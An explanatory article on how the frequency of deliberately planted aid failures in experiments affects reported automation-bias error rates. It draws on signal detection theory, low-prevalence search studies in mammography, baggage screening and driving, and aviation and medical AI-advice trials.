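# How the Frequency of Aid Failures in Experiments Affects Measured Automation-Bias Error Rates

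## Aid failures, operator errors and the rates that experiments report

Automation bias is the tendency of people who work with an automated aid to rely on it too heavily, even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers measure it by making the aid give wrong advice and counting how often people follow it, so they have to choose how often the aid will be wrong. Suppose a program that advises radiologists on X-ray images is wrong in 1 case out of 1,000 in a hospital. A radiologist who reads 50 images a day would meet about one failure a month. In a laboratory study, experimenters might make the same program wrong in 1 case out of 10, and the radiologist would meet five failures a day. If radiologists miss 40% of the failures in the laboratory, they would not necessarily miss 40% in the hospital, where failures are much rarer.

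An aid failure is a case in which the aid gives wrong advice or gives no alert when it should. The person using the aid, here called the operator, can then make two kinds of error. An omission error occurs when the operator misses a problem because the aid did not report it, and a commission error occurs when the operator follows wrong advice. The distinction goes back to aviation research by Mosier and colleagues. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on algorithmic advice in hiring, still uses their wording as its formal definition.

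*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) illustrates omission errors with the first fatal US accident involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver had been watching a movie. Clinicians made commission errors in a study that *Black Box Warning* cites, accepting a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases.

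Operators also miss things when they have no aid, so a raw count of misses overstates the aid's effect. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* accounts for this with a control condition in which participants had no alerts. When the prescribing software failed to show alerts, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than those in the control condition. Participants also made 13.5% more omission than commission errors overall, but the difference was significant only in simple scenarios with interruptions. A single "automation-bias rate" that pools the two error types can therefore depend on which kind of failure the experimenters included.

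### Aid-failure prevalence, target prevalence and the conditional error rate

Aid-failure prevalence is the share of all cases in which the aid fails, which is 0.1% in the hospital above and 10% in the laboratory. Target prevalence is the share of cases that contain what the operator is searching for, such as a cancer or a weapon, and it does not depend on whether the operator has an aid. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* gives an incidence of about 115 per 100,000 for breast cancer in Australia. The conditional error rate is the share of aid failures that the operator fails to catch, and experiments on automation bias usually report this rate.

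People easily confuse target prevalence with aid-failure prevalence, because in a screening task both are small in practice and large in the laboratory. Suppose an aid misses 10% of cancers and wrongly flags 5% of healthy women. If it screens 100,000 women, of whom 115 have cancer, it will stay silent on 11 or 12 cancers and raise about 5,000 false flags. Target prevalence is then 0.115% and aid-failure prevalence about 5%, but the silent failures, the only ones that can lead to an omission error, make up roughly 1 case in 8,700. If an experimenter then fills half of a reading list with cancers, silent failures rise to 5% of cases, more than 400 times their share in the screening population, although the aid itself has not changed.

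An experimenter who adds targets has thus changed two things at once. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without an aid. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) examined this low-prevalence effect in a meta-analysis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

A hospital that wants to know how many patients an aid's failures will harm needs a further figure, the per-case error rate:

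per-case error rate = aid-failure prevalence × conditional error rate

With the numbers of the opening example, and two guesses about what happens at work:

| Setting | Aid-failure prevalence | Conditional error rate | Per-case error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Work, if operators catch as many failures | 0.1% | 40% | 0.04% |
| Work, if operators miss twice as many | 0.1% | 80% | 0.08% |

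The per-case rate drops by a factor of 100 in the second row and 50 in the third. A hospital could therefore see very few errors even if its readers catch hardly any of the aid's failures. The formula holds only when the conditional error rate and the prevalence come from the same setting, so using a conditional rate from a different setting may give the wrong result.

Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system, which were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time without the wrong suggestions and 19.8% of the time with them, while very experienced readers dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%. The conditional error rates, given a wrong suggestion, were thus about 80% and 55%. Multiplying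 these by the aid-failure prevalence of 30% gives 24% and 16% of all cases. If the aid were wrong once in 1,000 cases and the 80% rate still held, the inexperienced readers would make 8 such errors in 10,000 cases.

Papers do not always make clear which rate they are reporting. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI prediction. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong prediction. The paper reports an automation bias rate of 7%, which is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right and this error was impossible.

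A reader who takes the 7% for a conditional error rate may greatly overestimate the experts' resistance to wrong predictions. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold for 4 of the 20 images. The experts would then have faced 112 wrong predictions, and the 38 switches would be 34% of them. The conditional error rate would be at least that high, because the count leaves out anyone who was wrong both times. Rosbach and colleagues note that their 7% agrees with rates of 6% to 11% from other medical fields, but that agreement means little unless the aids in those studies were wrong about equally often.

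### Why experimenters plant failures

A conditional error rate is the share of aid failures that participants miss, so it is hard to estimate when the aid rarely fails. At an aid-failure prevalence of 0.1%, a session of 200 cases contains 0.2 failures on average, and about 82% of such sessions contain none. Thirty participants would encounter six failures in total, on average. If participants truly miss 40% of failures, the standard error of an estimate from six failures is 20 percentage points, so the study could plausibly report almost any rate from near zero to nearly 80%.

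At a prevalence of 10%, each participant sees 20 failures in the same session, for a total of 600 across the study. The standard error falls to 2 points, or somewhat more after accounting for the similarity between answers from the same person. Collecting 600 failures at the workplace rate would take 600,000 cases, or 3,000 sessions.

For that reason, most experimenters use seeded failures, which are aid failures they plant on purpose. Planting failures also lets the experimenter know the right answer. When an operator at work overlooks something that the aid also missed, it may take months for anyone to find out, if anyone does.

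Some researchers plant no errors, but their aid still fails often. Rosbach and colleagues ran a real detection model on their tissue images, partly so that participants would face realistic errors. However, they had trained the model on just one of the three image collections they drew on, and only about half of the study images yielded highly accurate detections. Participants therefore often saw results that were quite inaccurate. The relevant figure for any such study is how often the aid failed, whether or not the failures were planted.

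The drawback of making an aid fail often in an experiment is that participants can notice. Someone who has caught three bad suggestions in the first half hour has more reason to check the next one carefully than someone at work whose aid has been right for weeks.

### Catching a failure as signal detection

Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, can help describe what "looking harder" might involve. In its usual form, an observer decides whether a signal, such as a faint tone, is present. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying the theory to people who oversee AI systems, with the system's error as the signal. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) takes the same approach to monitoring AI systems, and *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* describes two online experiments that use the theory to study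 how well people check information extracted by an AI system.

Here, the signal is that the aid is wrong. In each case the operator gathers some evidence against the aid, such as a shadow on the image where the aid marked nothing, or a dose that looks too high for the patient. This evidence is noisy, so correct advice sometimes looks doubtful and wrong advice sometimes looks fine. In the simplest version of the theory, which *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* briefly describes, the strength of the evidence follows two normal distributions with the same spread, one for cases with the signal and one for cases without it.

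Put the mean of the correct-advice distribution at 0 and use its standard deviation as the unit. The mean of the aid-failure distribution then lies at d′, the operator's sensitivity, which expresses how well the operator can tell wrong advice from right. The operator rejects the advice whenever the evidence exceeds some amount x, the criterion. A miss is an aid failure whose evidence falls below x, and the share of failures that the operator misses is

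miss rate = Φ(x − d′)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a given point. With d′ = 2 and x = 1, the miss rate is Φ(−1), or 16%. This is the conditional error rate in another notation. The same operator will also reject some correct advice, in a share 1 − Φ(x) of the cases in which the aid is right, which here is 16% as well.

The miss rate can rise for two reasons. An operator who starts to demand more evidence, moving x from 1 to 2 while d′ stays at 2, misses 50% of failures. An operator who keeps x at 1 but checks less carefully, so that d′ drops from 2 to 1, also misses 50%. An experiment that reports only the conditional error rate cannot distinguish these cases. The rate at which operators reject correct advice does distinguish them, because it falls to 2% for the first operator and stays at 16% for the second. Sensitivity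 can be calculated from the two rates as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of failures caught, F is the share of correct advice rejected, and z is the inverse of Φ.

Rare failures give an operator a motive for each change, starting with the change in criterion. With d′ = 2 and x = 1, an operator rejects correct advice about 1.7 times for every failure caught when the aid fails in 10% of cases, and about 190 times when it fails in 0.1%. If each rejection means a second scan or a phone call to a colleague, few people would keep that up, and people can adjust their criterion to the payoffs.

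Sensitivity depends on how much evidence the operator collects, and collecting it takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants working on an annotation task were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so required extra effort. The experiment studied the effort of correcting and did not vary how often the AI was wrong, so it supports the argument only indirectly. But an operator who finds checking laborious and almost never catches an error has little to gain from continuing to check.

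### From an experiment to a risk analysis

Risk analysts have the most practical interest in these rates. They estimate how often a chain of events at a nuclear plant or similar installation would end in an accident. Where a person is supposed to stop the chain of events, they need a human error probability. *10.4 Quantifying Human Error Probability (HEP)*, a textbook section, defines this as the probability that someone will make an error when performing a given task. Many analysts take the value from the tables of a US handbook for nuclear power plants, and use historical data and other sources for tasks it does not cover.

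Operating records seldom contain enough errors on any one task to estimate its error rate. Xing and Chang (2018), in *Use of IDHEAS to Generalize Human Performance Data*, described the ideal as the same people repeating the same task thousands of times in an identical context, and then again in every other context. Because nobody has such data, staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have assembled error data from plant operations, simulators, other industries, expert judgment and published experiments. They have used most of it to develop the NRC's own method for calculating human error probabilities. An experiment with seeded failures is an obvious source of data on the task "notice that the aid is wrong", because it supplies a known number of failures and a count of those that people missed.

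The analyst then applies the per-case formula, multiplying how often the aid fails by the probability that the operator does not catch the failure. The analyst may mistakenly use a rate that already includes the prevalence of failures, such as the 7% from the pathology study, and so count their rarity twice. If 4 in 20 predictions were wrong, as assumed for illustration, the estimated risk would be about five times too low. Careful reading prevents this mistake, but it is harder to avoid the mistake of using a conditional error rate that was computed correctly but comes from a setting where the aid failed every tenth time.

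Regulators of AI may soon face the same choice. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) suggest that testers could check this by having overseers monitor a system for a set time and recording whether the overseers detect its erroneous outputs. If the system rarely errs, the testers will have to plant errors or wait a very long time.

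The conditional error rate might stay the same when failures become rare if operators check every case by a fixed routine, or if a session is too short for them to learn how often the aid fails. If they adjust their criterion or effort to how often they expect the aid to fail, laboratory rates will be too low for the workplace, and an analyst would need to correct them before use. The signal detection model offers one way to do so, but experiments that compare frequent failures with rare ones are needed to measure how much the rate changes in practice.

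## Mammograms read at two cancer prevalences

Breast screening can be used to compare rare and frequent events in real professional work, although the events are cancers, not aid failures. About three or four in every 1,000 women screened in North America have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, so a radiologist may read hundreds of normal mammograms between cancers. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether radiologists miss more cancers at this low prevalence than in a session where half the cases are cancers.

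### The same cases in the clinic and in a test session

Birdwell, a radiologist, selected 100 mammograms. Fifty showed a cancer, and fifty came from women who had no sign of cancer for at least two more years. Some of the cancers were known to be difficult because a radiologist had read the mammogram as normal one or two years before the cancer was found, and Birdwell could see the lesion in hindsight.

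Over nine months, the team added these cases under fictitious names to the regular workload of a large academic hospital, where radiologists read screening mammograms in batches hours or days after the examination. Fourteen radiologists with 5 to 30 years of experience had agreed to take part, and each inserted case went to only one of them. The insertions raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. None of the radiologists reported noticing anything unusual about an inserted case, and they learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file a final abnormal report on it.

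Nine months after this phase ended, six of the fourteen read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. They knew that they were in a study. The error rates were:

| | Clinic, about 1% cancers | Test session, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The difference in missed cancers was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. All six readers in the test session found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, so those seven were plainly visible to a radiologist who was looking for them. Each of the other eight was found by at least one reader, which is weaker evidence that they were visible, because the six readers had six chances to find each cancer and the clinic had only one.

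The two phases differed in more than prevalence. In the clinic the readers believed that a patient's health depended on their report, and in the laboratory they knew it did not. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them more careful in the clinic, which would have made the measured difference between the phases smaller. The pace and interruptions of a working day could have made it larger. The groups of readers also differed, but the pattern was the same when the team counted only the clinical readings by the six readers who took part in both phases (41% of the total).

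A cleaner experiment would be very hard to run. Radiologists would notice at once if even 10% of their screening cases had cancer, and a laboratory session at 1% prevalence would need about 5,000 mammograms to include the same 50 cancers. The compromise makes the clinical miss rate imprecise. The 30% figure comes from 15 misses in 50 readings and has a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 44%, so a correction factor based on the ratio of 30% to 12% would also be imprecise.

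A rough estimate from the two error rates, using the formula d′ = z(H) − z(F), puts the readers' sensitivity at about 1.8 in the test session and 1.4 in the clinic, while their criterion x rose from about 0.6 to 0.8. The change in criterion alone would have raised misses only from 12% to 17%, so the readers may also have been worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue in the clinic, but the evidence for this is thin. Five fewer false alarms among the 50 healthy cases would be enough for a stricter criterion to explain the whole rise in misses, and pooling the answers of fourteen people with different criteria makes their sensitivity look lower than it is.

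Results from other medical studies are mixed. Evans and colleagues cite evidence of a prevalence effect among experts who screen for cervical cancer. They also cite laboratory work by Gur and colleagues in which prevalence did not change the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a measure of how well readers separate diseased from healthy cases regardless of the criterion they use. A shift in criterion alone would leave that area unchanged, and a later reanalysis of the same data found a change in the readers' confidence ratings. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* is harder to reconcile with the mammogram result. Even novices in that experiment did not miss more lesions when lesions were rare, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

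### Rare tools in a laboratory search

The mammogram study grew out of a non-medical experiment. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among other objects in cluttered displays that roughly imitated X-rays of suitcases. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found the effect in professionals too, in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, which used data from a baggage-screening game for smartphones, suggests that detection keeps getting worse as prevalence falls well below 1%.

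Kunar, Rich and Wolfe list three proposed mechanisms. People may demand more evidence before they report a target, stop searching too early, or press the wrong key out of habit. More than one may operate in the same task. They have different implications for aid failures, so it matters how much each contributes.

### A stricter criterion

Demanding more evidence for a rare target is often the right thing to do. Consider an observer who wants to make as few errors as possible and regards a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. This observer should report a target whenever a target is more likely than not, given the evidence. If p is the target prevalence, the odds of a target are p/(1 − p) before the observer looks. Evidence of strength x multiplies these odds by the height of the target distribution at x divided by the height of the non-target distribution, which for two normal curves with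 the same spread is exp(d′x − d′²/2). The odds are even when

x = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′

This is the ideal criterion, a standard result that textbooks usually credit to Green and Swets (1966). Its first term is the point halfway between the two distributions. The second term is zero when half of the cases contain a target and grows as targets become rare, because a doubtful-looking case is then more likely to be one of the many harmless ones. For an observer with d′ = 2, the formula gives:

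| Target prevalence | Ideal criterion x | Targets missed | Non-targets reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 4.5 | 99% | less than 0.001% |

At a prevalence of 1%, an observer who follows the formula misses nine targets in ten but makes an error in about 1% of cases. An observer who kept the criterion at 1.0 would make errors in 16% of cases, nearly all of them false alarms.

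In cancer screening, a miss is worse than a false alarm. If it is k times as bad, the ideal criterion drops by ln(k)/d′, and at a prevalence of 1%, a k of 99 completely cancels the effect of rarity. The radiologists in the clinic seem to have given misses more weight than false alarms, but less than 99 times as much. At the sensitivity they showed in the test session, they would have missed about 95% of the cancers if they had used the ideal criterion for equally bad errors, but they missed 30%.

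Most of the experimental evidence suggests that prevalence mainly affects the criterion. Caruso and colleagues' meta-analysis combined 62 comparisons between a prevalence near 50% and a lower one. When targets were rare, the criterion was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while sensitivity did not change reliably. The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies found larger shifts, which can be a sign that null results went unpublished, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include. In *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, sensitivity fell slightly with prevalence, but the change was tiny compared with the shift in criterion.

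### Quitting early and pressing the wrong key

Wolfe and colleagues first explained their 2005 result by early quitting. A person who keeps answering "absent", and is nearly always right, gradually spends less time on each display and eventually stops before the average time it takes to find a target. Response times from a later experiment by Fleck and Mitroff support this, since answers leading up to a missed target were 231 milliseconds faster than those leading up to a found one. CREST's *Detecting rare targets*, a summary from a British centre for security research, adds that people looking for rare targets tend to look at each object only once, if at all.

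According to the same summary, people often look straight at a rare target and fail to identify it, which quitting early cannot explain. Making people slow down does not seem to help much either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and other colleagues tried in 2007, including forcing slower responses and having two people search together. The only one that worked was adding short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, among the long stretches of rare ones. It also increased false alarms, as one would expect if the bursts had loosened people's criterion.

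Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, describes the usual pattern as a combination of a stricter criterion and a shorter search. The balance may depend on the task, since *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects early quitting as the explanation in searches of moving displays.

The third mechanism bears most directly on whether laboratory results apply to professional work. Two years after the original experiment, Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, proposed that people see many of the rare targets but press "absent" before they realise it. Twenty young adults searched for tools among toys, fruit, clothing and birds, at prevalences of 50%, 10% and 2%. Ten of them could reverse their last answer by pressing another key during the next trial.

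| Tools missed at a prevalence of | 50% | 10% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction possible | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Correction possible, first answers | 8% | 19% | 27% |
| Correction possible, final answers | 4% | 10% | 10% |

The two groups gave similar first answers, and 94% of the corrections fixed a miss. People who could not correct themselves slowed down after missing a rare tool, although nobody had told them of the error. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity mostly causes errors of action. They thought such slips were unlikely to explain missed tumours, because radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, whereas their own participants answered in under three seconds. They also suggested that experimenters who let people correct their answers might safely include more targets than occur in practice, because prevalence would then not affect the results. If that were true of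 aid failures too, error rates measured with frequent seeded failures would need no adjustment.

Their data support this less strongly than the title suggests. Even after corrections, the miss rate rose from 4% to 10%, and a test with ten people could easily fail to detect a real difference of that size. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with a paper titled *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. The benefit of correction seems to depend on how difficult the task is, since a second glance easily reveals a tool in a sparse display but may not reveal a faint lesion.

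*The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) quotes the abstract of another experiment, a simulated baggage search in which 98% of the bags contained targets. People made more false alarms, as a looser criterion predicts, but they did not speed up their very frequent "present" answers. Prevalence can therefore change the errors people make without making them answer hastily. Slips of the finger are also unlikely to explain the errors in the mammogram study, because the radiologists had to mark where the lesion was and recommend whether to investigate further.

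### Road hazards in half the clips or in 4%

Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, used a driving task in which viewers could not stop searching early because every clip lasted a fixed third of a second. Sixteen licensed drivers watched dashboard-camera clips online and judged whether each contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road or a car braking suddenly. They completed one session with hazards in 50% of the clips and another with hazards in 4%, and learned after each answer whether it was correct.

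The drivers missed 18.2% of the hazards in the first condition and 39.7% in the second, while false alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4%. Sensitivity barely changed (2.31 and 2.53). The criterion, which Kosovicheva and colleagues measured from the midpoint between the two distributions, moved from 0.24 to 0.99. By the ideal-criterion formula, an observer with the same sensitivity should have moved it by about 1.3 if misses and false alarms were equally serious, so the drivers made somewhat more than half of the ideal adjustment.

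Further experiments with new participants changed one thing at a time:

| Condition | Missed when hazards were common | Missed when hazards were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after every answer (50% or 4%) | 18.2% | 39.7% |
| No feedback on individual answers (50% or 4%) | 23.6% | 26.6% |
| Feedback on misses only (50% or 4%) | 16.1% | 25.6% |
| Full feedback, answers correctable (50% or 4%) | 18.0% | 34.1% |
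| Full feedback, lower prevalences (10% or 1%) | 36.6% | 56.9% |

Most of the effect remained when participants could correct their answers, contrary to what Fleck and Mitroff had found with tools. In the experiment with the lowest prevalences, half of the participants read a warning that people tend to miss rare events and an instruction to look out for them, but this made no significant difference. The 56.9% figure is imprecise because each person saw only five hazards at 1% prevalence.

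To test whether rarity also makes people miss the most dangerous hazards, Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, combined these results with ratings from 48 other drivers of how hazardous each clip was. People missed fewer of the hazards in the most dangerous quarter, but they still missed about twice as many of them when hazards were rare as when they were common.

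Feedback made more difference than any other factor in the table. Without it, the gap between rare and common hazards shrank to three percentage points and was no longer significant. Caruso and colleagues found the same tendency across studies, with the criterion shifting more in experiments that gave feedback after every trial. They infer that such experiments may overstate the effect for workplaces where people seldom learn whether they were right. A likely reason is that feedback teaches people how rare targets are. In some classification tasks without feedback, people become more willing to report a category as it grows rare. When blue dots became scarce in one experiment, participants started to call purplish dots blue.

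This is hard to reconcile with the results for radiologists, who missed many more cancers in the clinic even though screening readers get no immediate feedback on most cases. Radiologists may not need that feedback because they already know from years of practice that cancers are rare, while participants in an online experiment have only half an hour to form an impression of how common hazards are. CREST reports that the long-term history of how often a target appears influences people more than recent trials or predictions do.

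### From missed cancers to missed aid failures

The ideal-criterion formula also applies to aid failures, with p as the prevalence of failures and the signal being that the aid is wrong. An operator with d′ = 2 who tries only to minimise the number of errors would miss 54% of the failures at a prevalence of 10% and 99% at a prevalence of 0.1%. Real operators probably adjust their criterion less than that, as the drivers did, and will adjust it even less if following wrong advice has serious consequences. But a stricter criterion would still make the conditional error rate higher at work than in an experiment with frequent failures.

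The finding that sensitivity stays the same is much less likely to carry over to aid failures. A cancer is in the image itself, and a radiologist searches every image for it. An aid failure is a conflict between the aid's advice and other evidence, so an operator can notice it only after gathering that evidence. An operator with a reliable aid can accept its advice without opening the patient's record or reading the instrument, and their sensitivity for that case is then zero. The search experiments didn't allow this shortcut because people had to give their own answer to each display, so the stable d′ in those experiments is weak evidence about operators who can choose whether to check.

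In a task such as screening, a rare target becomes even less likely when the aid flags nothing. The aid from the earlier example misses 10% of cancers and wrongly flags 5% of healthy women. It therefore leaves 95% of healthy women and 10% of women with cancer unflagged, so the absence of a flag multiplies the odds against cancer by 9.5. If the reader's own evidence is independent of the aid's, the ideal criterion rises by ln(9.5)/d′, or about 1.1 for a reader with d′ = 2. This adds to the rise caused by the rarity of cancer itself. Trusting the absence of a flag is usually reasonable, but it makes the cancers that the aid missed harder to catch. Readers in the study by Evans and colleagues already had such an aid, because the mammograms carried computer-aided detection overlays, but the analysis compared misses by prevalence and not by what the software had marked.

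Rare cancers can raise omission errors and lower commission errors. A radiologist who requires strong evidence before reporting a cancer, because cancers are rare, will miss more of the cancers the aid did not flag but will more readily dismiss a false flag on a healthy woman. If the aid is also seldom wrong, the radiologist has a reason to accept its flags, which pushes commission errors back up. An experiment with higher rates of cancer and aid failure than the clinic changes both influences, so it could raise or lower commission errors.

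In this literature, the task most like catching an aid failure may be deciding whether two photographs show the same unfamiliar person, because both require noticing a mismatch rather than an object. Caruso and colleagues cite work by Papesh and colleagues in which people missed more mismatches when mismatches were rare, but only if they received feedback on their accuracy. Operators who seldom find out that their aid was wrong might therefore adjust less to rare failures than participants who are told after every trial whether they were right. But an operator who has worked with a good aid for years, or has heard that it is nearly always right, may already expect very few failures and stop looking for them even without feedback.

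## How often the aid fails in published automation-bias experiments

The error rates usually quoted for automation bias come from experiments in which the aid failed often. In a well-known student experiment of the 1990s, it failed in 12% of events, and in several trials of AI advice for doctors from 2025 and 2026, it was wrong in half of the cases. The experiments also differed in what participants knew about the aid and how long it worked correctly before its first failure, both of which could affect how carefully people checked.

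### Twelve failures in a hundred flight events

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, then at NASA's Ames Research Center, did much of the early research on automation bias. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on five studies, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights, each lasting just over eight minutes. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map for events that called for a button press, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Each student encountered 100 of these events.

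Half of the students had an aid that announced the events and gave instructions for responding to them. It did not announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others, so the aid-failure prevalence was 12%. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but said that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Students could therefore be certain whether the aid was right by checking the gauges and the map.

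The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events that it did not announce, while those without it missed 0.18 of them (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of the six wrong instructions. One student followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six. In her discussion, Skitka puts the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events at 65%, but an average of 2.44 misses out of six means it was at most 59%.

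This appears to be the experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes the published study as having the same 80 students, split into two groups, and the same assurance about the ordinary instruments.

The two kinds of error together came to 6.4 per 100 events, which is the per-case error rate. Students with the aid still performed better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events compared with 83.7 for those without it, because it helped them on the 88 events where it was right. These averages imply that, if students kept catching the same share of failures, the aid would reduce correct responses overall once it failed in more than about 20% of events.

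Afterwards, the students with the aid estimated that it had announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions had been right. The true figure was 94% for each. They believed that the aid failed about three times as often as it did, yet they still missed many of its failures. Students who thought wrong instructions were more common tended to make fewer errors, with correlations of −0.35 for omission errors and −0.44 for commission errors. This could be because people check more when they expect failures, or because students who checked more caught and remembered more wrong instructions.

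Another of the five studies helps explain how students could doubt the aid and follow it anyway. Seventy students imagined they were flying a plane whose computer indicated a problem in one engine while the gauges indicated a problem in the other. The experimenters told them how often each source was correct, varying the figures from 50% upwards, and most students followed the more reliable source. They showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people who follow wrong instructions in the simulator probably did not look at the gauges, since people who know what the gauges show do not dismiss them.

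Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, call this weak automation bias, and call the bias strong when people follow the aid despite knowing of the evidence against it. The frequency of failures probably matters more for the weak form, which depends on whether people look at the evidence at all. The engine scenario cannot show how often people look, because the question gave students the gauge readings and they had no joystick task to distract them.

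Another simulator study used the same aid with 144 students, who flew alone or in pairs. The aid again failed silently six times and gave six wrong instructions, but over four flights instead of eight. If these flights had as many events each as the earlier ones, the aid failed in about 24% of about 50 events. Participants made 31% of the possible omission errors and 54% of the possible commission errors, compared with 41% and 65% in the first study. These lower rates are consistent with frequent failures making people check more.

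Most of the drop in commission errors came from training, however. Students who had learned about automation bias followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and students whose trainers told them they must verify every instruction followed 55%. Those with the usual training followed 64%, nearly the same share as in the first study. Doubling the prevalence therefore had no visible effect on commission errors, although this compares two separate experiments and relies on an estimated number of events. Training did not significantly affect omission errors, so it does not explain why those fell.

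### One false recommendation in an engine fire

In 1992 Mosier, Palmer and Degani put pilots in a full flight simulation in which the aid failed once. During an engine fire, an automated checklist recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of the pilots with the automated checklist followed this recommendation, and 25% of those with a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

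The aid-failure prevalence in this design is hard to define. Each crew received one false recommendation, which is rare among all the events of a flight but is 100% of the engine fires. The study was closer to real work than the student experiments in one respect, because the crews could not learn from earlier failures in the same session.

Of the pilots given automated advice, 75% shut down the wrong engine, while students followed 65% of wrong instructions. We would expect this difference if people are worse at catching rare failures, but the pilots were also professionals in an emergency, and their instruments may have been harder to interpret than the students' gauges. The automated advice cannot explain all of the pilots' errors, because a quarter of those with a traditional checklist also shut down the wrong engine.

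One failure per crew also yields very little data. If 12 crews had used the automated checklist, 75% would be nine crews, with a 95% confidence interval from about 47% to 91%, which includes the students' 65%.

### Wrong advice in half of the cases

A doctor needs several minutes to work through a written case, so trials of AI advice in medicine tend to have few cases per person and a large share of wrong advice. *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) describes a registered randomised trial in which physicians would diagnose six cases, in random order, with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations would contain deliberate errors.

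*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included judging the output of language models, and they could choose whether to consult the model's recommendations. Physicians in the group with planted errors chose the right diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group.

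These percentages are averages over all six cases, including the three in which neither group received planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the physicians with planted errors were wrong in about 38% of the cases where the advice was flawed, compared with 9.5% for physicians without planted errors. The reported difference of 14 points therefore depends directly on how many cases the experimenters planted errors in. With one flawed case in six and the same error rate on flawed cases, the difference would have been about 5 points.

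*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with the same share of errors, in which 72 physicians saw recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, and a coloured light next to each recommendation showing how accurate three language models judged it to be. This group scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning. Because the same physicians received both, the trial cannot show whether the stated accuracy made any difference. A model's test score is also a poor guide to the reliability of advice that experimenters made wrong half of the time.

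In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 written breast-imaging cases in random order, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Half of all the estimates were deliberately wrong. Residents recommended the right next step in 84.0% of cases with a correct estimate and 67.3% of cases with a wrong one. They also rated their confidence in the AI on a five-point scale in every case, which may have encouraged them to look for errors. The median rating was 4 for correct estimates and 2 for wrong ones, so residents were often suspicious of the wrong estimates.

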